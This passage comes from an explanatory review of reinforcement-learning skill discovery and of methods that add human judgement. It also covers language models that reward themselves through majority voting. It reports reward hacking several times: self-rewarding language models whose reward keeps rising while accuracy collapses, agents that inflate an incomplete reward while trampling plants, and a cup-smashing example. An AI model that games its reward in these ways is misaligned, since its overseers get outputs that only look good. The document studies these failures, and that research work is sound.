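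The ant counted as reaching a waypoint when its centre of mass came within half a metre of the waypoint, so the discriminator's input was exactly the quantity the task depended on. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this input adds supervision, and they did so only for this task.

In the kitchen, a discriminator given only the cup's position would not reward the robot for smashing the cup where it stood. But the robot could still earn the full reward by smashing the cup and carrying the pieces to different places.

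DADS, another skill-discovery method, can be set to favour differences in horizontal position, which produces skills that travel in different directions. Lindner and colleagues turned this option off when they wanted other kinds of behaviour for their imitation tests. The half cheetah's skills then included balancing on its front leg and making big leaps.

The rule for ending episodes can also favour a task, as it did for DIAYN's hopper. Keeping or removing DIAYN's constant −ln p(z) can do the same, because to make that choice the designer has to know whether the agent should stay alive or finish quickly.

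The rule for ending an episode also affects a policy's measured performance. Lindner and colleagues' hopper policies, learned from a single state, had an average return of 68 when a fall ended the episode and 1,850 when the episode continued with a penalty for falling.

METRA's choice of distance also helps, since it favours travelling far, which is what many locomotion tasks require.

Information about the task also enters when someone uses the task reward to choose the best skill after training. DIAYN's half cheetahs learned to run both forwards and backwards. The standard task rewards running forwards, and Lindner and colleagues used the opposite reward to define running backwards as a task. DIAYN's reward is the same for both skills if they are equally recognisable, so choosing between them requires the task reward.

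Choosing one of 50 skills can supply up to log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of information about the task. The choice can also make a large difference to the score. DIAYN's hopper skills, for example, scored from less than 100 to more than 1,000 on the standard task. If each skill independently had a 2% chance of solving a task, at least one of 50 would solve it 64% of the time. Varied skills make the choice valuable only if one of them suits the task, and the ant had no skill for running straight ahead.

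### Language models that reward themselves

Language models can get better at maths without anyone telling them which answers are correct. In majority voting, the model answers a problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. Other methods reward the model for being confident in what it writes.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. Early on, training with a majority-vote reward worked at least as well as training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Better settings only delayed this collapse. With the most stable ones, it came after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

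Rewards based on confidence could fail in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers the probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse by what they call sharpening, meaning that the model becomes more certain of the answers it already favours. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If the model trained fully on one round of votes, the new probability would be

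p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Training the model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward changed its answer from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more certain.

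The argument about the two households also applies to majority voting. Replacing the list of correct answers would not change the votes or the rewards. Majority voting can still help because the model has already learned a lot of maths, mostly from human-written text, so its most common answer is often correct. The robots in the empty kitchens have no comparable knowledge of what their owners want.

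One experiment shows that the gains don't depend on correct votes. He et al. trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of its majority answers on those problems were correct, but the model still improved on two sets of other problems. It seems to have become more certain of its majority answers there too, and more of those were right.

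Training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while accuracy fell. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified case with two possible answers per problem and a vote over three samples.

In this model, each problem has its own parameter, but all problems also share one that moves their answers in the same direction, such as a general liking for a certain number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared one is affected by all of them. A small shared bias grows as long as the model's favourite answers have a probability below about 79%, and shrinks once they are above it. With more problems, each one takes longer to reach 79%, so the bias has more time to grow. It takes over when the number of problems exceeds roughly

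N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the initial size of the bias and λ is how strongly it affects each problem. A problem initially sharpens at the rate F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), and F* is that rate at p = 79%. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the limit is about 170 problems if the favourite answers start at 60%, and about 850 if they start at 70%. If they start above 79%, the simplified model never collapses.

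Ding also trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But in predicting which runs would collapse, the theory was right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

DIAYN, which He and colleagues mention as a related method, also rewards a kind of confidence. But its discriminator must assign high probability to the code that the agent drew at random, so there is a correct answer to compare with. If all the skills lead to the same state, the discriminator can do no better than chance and the reward is zero. By contrast, a language model that gives the same answer to every problem earns the full majority-vote reward.

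Majority voting reduces the entropy H(answer | problem) but does nothing to keep H(answer) high. High mutual information between problem and answer requires both. Ding took a step in this direction by testing a bonus for varied answers across each batch of problems. The bonus stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but the transformer then developed a different shared bias and still lost accuracy. High mutual information wouldn't guarantee correct answers anyway, since it is also high if every problem has its own wrong answer.

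A majority-vote reward can't show when to stop training, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls. He et al. use the time of collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with correct answers, and say that this needs no correct answers. But they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate, which they measure by comparing the rewards with the correct ones.

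They expect more from rewards based on outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. They also had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. This worked much better than an entropy reward, and one instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A model can check its own work on Countdown because people wrote a rule for what counts as a solution.

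## Adding human judgement to skill discovery

A robot that practises in an empty kitchen can't learn whether its owners want their cups upright or smashed, but someone who watches a little of the practice can tell it. Several methods add such judgements to a discovery reward, so that the robot still looks for varied skills, but mostly among behaviours that people would accept. In most of the experiments, a program with access to a hidden reward answers in place of a person, so the label counts usually refer to simulated answers.

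### Comparing pairs of behaviours

*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) has people compare short segments of behaviour. It uses their choices to find regions of the state space that they like, then learns skills that end there. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, point out a weakness in this earlier method of theirs, which is that nobody judges the route. A humanoid could bring a glass of water to the right place while carrying it awkwardly on its back. Their newer method, HaSD, judges every step, with the reward

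r = α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

The second term is LSD's discovery reward, which favours travelling far in the direction of the code z. The first is a learned estimate r̂ of what the person likes, multiplied by a weight α, which is 0.2 in the main experiments. A network learns r̂ from comparisons by assuming that

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(Σ r̂ over A) / [exp(Σ r̂ over A) + exp(Σ r̂ over B)]

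Suppose segment A crosses a hazardous patch of floor and segment B goes around it. At first r̂ sums to 2 over A and 1 over B, so the network gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The person picks B, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers r̂ along A and raises it along B. After more comparisons, r̂ might be −2 in the patch and 1 elsewhere.

The method then updates φ and finally the policy. Suppose the code points straight across the patch. A full step into the patch earns 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.6. A step that turns 60 degrees to avoid it earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. On this step alone, the agent earns more by going around. With α = 0.1, the rewards would be 0.8 and 0.6, and it would earn more by going straight through.

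Hussonnois and colleagues tested HaSD on a point moving in a round room with four hazardous patches. The simulated person preferred segments that went far and avoided the patches. The settings allow for 1,280 comparisons. Afterwards, a second policy learned to reach random goals by choosing among the frozen skills, without information about the hazards. SMERL, one of the baselines, is designed to put high reward ahead of variety.

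| Skills | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD, no human judgement | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL, learning from comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| SMERL, given the hidden reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| DIAYN, no human judgement | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD nearly halved LSD's hazard cost and reached almost as many goals. With only 40 comparisons, its skills were about as poorly aligned as LSD's. The researchers also spent an hour making 1,400 comparisons themselves. They trained a reward model on these in advance and used it to label the agent's queries. The results were similar to those from the hidden reward.

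In another test, the simulated person preferred segments in which a robot moved a box far from its starting place. With every robot, HaSD moved the box over more of the room than LSD did. Only HaSD received feedback that favoured moving the box, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that the added term can lead an agent to behaviour it would neglect with the discovery reward alone.

### Reversing the sign of the weight

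Hussonnois and colleagues found that a negative α can produce skills contrary to human values, and recommend keeping it positive. They give no measurements, but the example above shows how it happens. With α = −0.2, the step into the hazardous patch earns 1.4 and the step around it earns 0.3. The person's answers and the learned r̂ are the same as before, but the negative α uses them to reward what the person dislikes.

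The researchers also trained a policy that takes α as an input, so users can choose their own balance between variety and alignment without giving more feedback. The policy was trained on values from 0 to 1, and it worked for new values within that range but not outside it. The clearest danger is therefore training with the wrong sign, whether by mistake or on purpose.

### Scoring states with videos or words

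*Do's and Don'ts* (2024) uses example videos. It trains a classifier to separate videos of wanted behaviour from videos of unwanted behaviour, and uses the classifier's output to scale the discovery reward. FoG, the method in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, replaces the videos with written descriptions. It relies on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text or images. Its reward is

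r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

where the second factor is METRA's reward. The score f is 1 if the new state is acceptable and a smaller number c, usually 0, if it isn't.

When the agent has exact measurements, a language model writes f as a short program. For the half cheetah, the program counts the robot as flipped if the angle of its front tip exceeds 90 degrees. When the agent has only images, a model called CLIP measures whether each image is closer to a description of the robot standing normally or to one of it flipping over.

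Suppose that rolling moves the cheetah by 1 unit per step in φ and running moves it by 0.8. METRA alone would reward rolling more. FoG collects an episode and uses CLIP to score every second image, applying each score to the next step as well. If c = 0 and a rolling cheetah is upside down half the time, half its rewards become 0 and its average falls to 0.5. Running still earns 0.8, so the policy update favours running. With c = 0.8, rolling would average 0.9 and the update would favour rolling instead. In the experiments, higher values of c led to more flipping.

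Given exact measurements, METRA's cheetah rolled over more than half the time, while FoG's learned not to roll. Given images, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes. FoG had the lowest flipping rate of the seven methods tested, and its cheetah ran consistently and covered about as much ground as METRA's. With *Do's and Don'ts*, trained on eight example videos, the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. These results are averages over three training runs.

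FoG needs no labels during training, only a pair of phrases. The human judgement comes mostly from the text and captions that the foundation models learned from. This helps with behaviour that is hard to define in code. The researchers asked for a "twisted" humanoid, then showed ten people pairs of videos comparing FoG with METRA. The participants picked FoG's humanoid as more twisted 90% of the time.

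Because FoG multiplies the rewards instead of adding them as HaSD does, a robot that stands still earns nothing, however good its posture. This keeps the robot moving, whereas an agent trained on CLIP's scores alone learned only static poses. But FoG can't reward a useful action that doesn't also move the robot in the direction of its code. A score of 0 also cancels penalties, so a robot that scores 0 for being upside down isn't penalized for stepping in the wrong direction.

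FoG also scores each state separately, so it may miss problems that only show up over a sequence of states.

### Naming kinds of behaviour

Comparisons become inefficient when people want several kinds of behaviour, such as running, jumping and backflips. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask for names instead. A person watches one short segment and either names the kind of behaviour or marks it as irrelevant. A network q learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill's code now specifies a category c, and the reward is

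r = exploration reward + diversity reward + w ln q(c | s, a)

The weight w starts at 0 and grows as labels come in. The last term has the same form as DIAYN's reward, but people define the categories, so a user can ask for a backflip.

Suppose half of all segments are irrelevant and the rest are divided equally among four wanted categories. A label then identifies a wanted behaviour half the time, however many categories there are. A comparison is informative about a particular category only if exactly one of the two segments belongs to it. The probability of this is 2 × 0.125 × 0.875, or 22%, and it falls to 6% with 16 categories. The paper's formula counts only one order of the two segments, so it gives half these values.

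Experiments in a round room divided into sectors support this argument. HaSD's coverage of the wanted sectors got worse once there were four or more, while the labelling method covered all of them fairly evenly, including when there were 16. On four simulated robots, with 1,400 simulated labels, the labelling method generally did better on later tasks than methods without human feedback. Its advantage over HaSD was clear only after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it outperformed ComSD, a related method with no human feedback, even with only 40 labels.

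The researchers also supplied 400 labels themselves for a room with four target sectors, which took about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because they accepted paths that ended just outside a target. The resulting skills still looked much the same as those learned from simulated labels. The researchers knew the task well and were judging pictures of paths, so someone new to the task would probably need longer to judge videos of a humanoid.

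### Starting from recorded movements

People can also provide all their guidance before practice begins. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* uses 20 recordings of human movement, covering walking, running, sidestepping, moving backward and punching. Contrastive training turns every state into a direction e(s) on a sphere, so that states from the same recording point the same way and different recordings point in different directions. The simulated humanoid then practises with the reward

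r = κ e(s)·z + constant

where κ is a fixed number. If z is the direction of a recording, the reward is highest for imitating it. Other values of z encourage variations. Practice alternates between the two, and every episode starts from a pose in one of the recordings.

The only sidestepping recording went to the right, but the humanoid learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts, which let it travel in many directions. It also learned to aim punches at new places. In a later test, a second policy had to reach goals while moving in a requested style. When asked to move backward to a goal in front of it, the humanoid took a long detour to keep moving backward. CALM, an imitation method trained on the same recordings, reached the goals but ignored the style and ran forward.

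The advantage was less clear for copies of the original movements. Their body positions were closer to the recordings than those produced by Meta-Motivo, another imitation method, in four of the five groups, but Meta-Motivo's movements were more natural by a statistical measure in four of the five.

### Preferences pooled from many people

In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study feedback from people who have different goals but all want to avoid unsafe behaviour. Each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

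Suppose trajectories last 100 steps and personal rewards are between −1 and 1 per step. Two trajectories can then differ by at most 200 in personal reward. If K is above 200, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on enough pooled comparisons will then also score every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The model can also learn the majority's personal preferences. Suppose there are ten possible trajectories, and one group supplies ten times as much data as everyone else, or 91% of the total. Another of Lin and Brown's theorems implies that the learned reward will rank all ten exactly as that group does. In a running task, they had the majority prefer a speed of 0 while others preferred a speed of 5, again with ten times as much data from the majority. The learned reward favoured safe behaviour, but it also overvalued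 the majority's preferred speed. Adding this reward to a new task that requires running fast would hinder the robot.

One remedy is to learn a set of skills that represents the different users' wishes, then train a higher-level policy to choose among them using only the new task's reward. If every skill is safe, nobody has to decide how much weight to give safety. The method greatly reduced safety costs compared with training on the task reward alone, and its task performance was close to that of methods with access to the true safety reward.

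The method relies on people agreeing about safety. In the example, with K above 200, no personal benefit could justify a single unsafe step, but people disagree about acceptable risks. A skill may also be safe only in the situations covered by the preference data, and the higher-level policy could start it in other situations.

### Leaving other things unchanged

Side effects are hard to prevent with feedback because people may not think to mention them, like the vase on the way to the purple door. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, use a general rule instead. Each skill has one or more target variables to change, and should leave the other variables as it found them. The reward is

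r = Σ rᵢ − ℓ

where rᵢ is a normal discovery reward calculated from target variable i alone. The penalty ℓ compares the values of the other variables at the beginning and end of the skill:

ℓ = √(Σⱼ (λ × change in variable j / range of variable j)²)

The experiments used 16 skills, so with a reward based on VIC or DIAYN, a skill with one target can earn at most ln 16, or 2.77. Trampling a plant changes a yes-or-no variable, which adds a penalty of λ. The main text gives λ as 10 and the appendix gives it as 4, but both are larger than the maximum reward. Trampling a second plant adds a smaller penalty than the first (4.1 instead of 10, if λ is 10) because of the square root in the penalty.

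An earlier method, DUSDi (2024), instead minimises the mutual information between a skill and the variables it isn't supposed to change. Colaço Carr and colleagues give the example of a robot arm near a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks the cup over, the cup's state doesn't reveal the skill, so DUSDi applies no penalty.

They tested both methods in three gridworlds. In one, the agent could pick up a tool in each of four rooms. They measured how many states it could reach by chaining skills, and adding the focused reward improved this score 5.3-fold for VIC, 2.7-fold for DIAYN and 3-fold for LSD. DUSDi explored about as well, but it did worse in the two worlds where side effects mattered. In one of these, the agent had to collect treasure from a patch of mud without tracking mud over too many cells. Only agents with focused skills succeeded, and these agents failed when λ was 0.

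In the most relevant test, agents received an incomplete task reward. For example, they earned a reward of 1 for gathering resources and reaching a corner, no matter how many plants they trampled. Agents with focused skills also did well on the true task, which required leaving the plants intact. The other agents increased the incomplete reward in ways that lowered the true one.

This protection needs no labels, but a person has to divide the world into variables, and a vase that isn't among those variables gets no protection. The penalty compares only the start and end of a skill, so a robot can make a temporary mess without penalty. It would also penalise changes that the agent didn't cause, such as a toy train moving along its track.

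### Mistakes in states that nobody labelled

A discovery reward encourages the agent to reach new states, where a learned judge has the fewest training examples and can make mistakes. In the comparison in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, the *Do's and Don'ts* classifier was more than 97% accurate on its training videos, but it had learned to use the colour of the ground, so it gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before.

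*Do's and Don'ts* originally used a plain floor for the images and gave the policy exact measurements. The FoG experiments used images throughout, so they needed METRA's coloured floor. Their result is better evidence of the risk of such shortcuts than of how well the original method works.

*COLLIE* avoids training a separate judge. People mark 20-step segments as bad, neutral or good, and the method judges every other state by its distance in φ from the nearest example of each. If these distances are d₀, d₁ and d₂, the weight on METRA's reward is

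w = (e^−d₁ + 2e^−d₂) / (e^−d₀ + e^−d₁ + e^−d₂)

A state at distances of 1, 3 and 4 has a weight of 0.20 because it is closest to a bad example. The method assumes that states a few time steps apart are usually about equally desirable. This assumption is least reliable at the edge of a hazard.

The weight does not show when it is unreliable. Distances of 101, 103 and 104 also give a weight of 0.20, although the state is far from anything a person has judged. COLLIE reduces this problem by having people label segments unlike those already labelled. The paper also proves an upper bound on the error rate, but the bound holds only as the number of labels goes to infinity.

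With 40 simulated labels, COLLIE did well on most tasks. Safe coverage was measured as the number of safe cells visited minus the number of unsafe ones. When an ant had to stay in the north, COLLIE scored 1,333, compared with 1,307 for a version of *Do's and Don'ts* that learned from feedback collected during training. When the ant had to stay within a limited range, COLLIE scored 362 and the *Do's and Don'ts* version scored −428. With a perfect judge, the score was 621. With only 10 labels on the northern task, COLLIE averaged 801, but the standard deviation between training runs was 654.

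Choosing which segments to show people can hide some wanted behaviour from them. The labelling method of Hussonnois and colleagues discards segments that its network predicts are irrelevant. This saves effort, since with random selection as few as 2% of the labels on one robot were for wanted behaviour. But if the network misclassifies a rare wanted behaviour as irrelevant, the person may never see it and correct the error.

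Random errors do less damage than systematic ones. If a judge reverses each score with probability b, a good state scores 1 with probability 1 − b, and a bad one with probability b. Good states still score higher on average as long as b is below one half. Hussonnois and colleagues found that 10% wrong labels did only limited harm, while more than 50% badly degraded the skills before fine-tuning. A classifier that relies on the colour of the floor makes the same mistake every time, so averaging over many states doesn't correct it.

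### What guidance costs in variety

Guidance is meant to reduce variety somewhat, since a robot that never flips has fewer behaviours than one that does. It matters more whether guidance also reduces the variety of acceptable behaviour. The results for *COLLIE* allow a rough answer, because the paper reports both the safe-coverage score and the share of visited cells that were safe, which together give approximate numbers of cells.

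| Ant's task | METRA, all cells | METRA, safe cells | COLLIE, all cells | COLLIE, safe cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | 2,410 | 490 | 1,420 | 1,380 |
| Avoid the holes | 2,390 | 1,780 | 1,420 | 1,280 |

In the northern task, guidance nearly tripled the number of safe cells the ant reached, because the ant stopped wasting effort elsewhere. In the task with holes, guidance reduced that number by more than a quarter, probably because an ant that isn't allowed to cross a hole has trouble reaching the safe ground behind it. Mistaken judgements don't explain the loss, since even the version with a perfect judge reached only about 1,310 safe cells.

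Guidance that is too strict can stop exploration almost entirely. When FoG gave no reward for flipped states, a four-legged robot rarely flipped but mostly stayed near its starting point. Raising the score for flipped states from 0 to 0.1 eliminated the flips and let the robot travel much further, perhaps because it could learn from its early, clumsy attempts. FoG was also less effective with two requirements at once. When the researchers used it to keep a cheetah upright and out of the area on the right, the cheetah stopped flipping but still went right.
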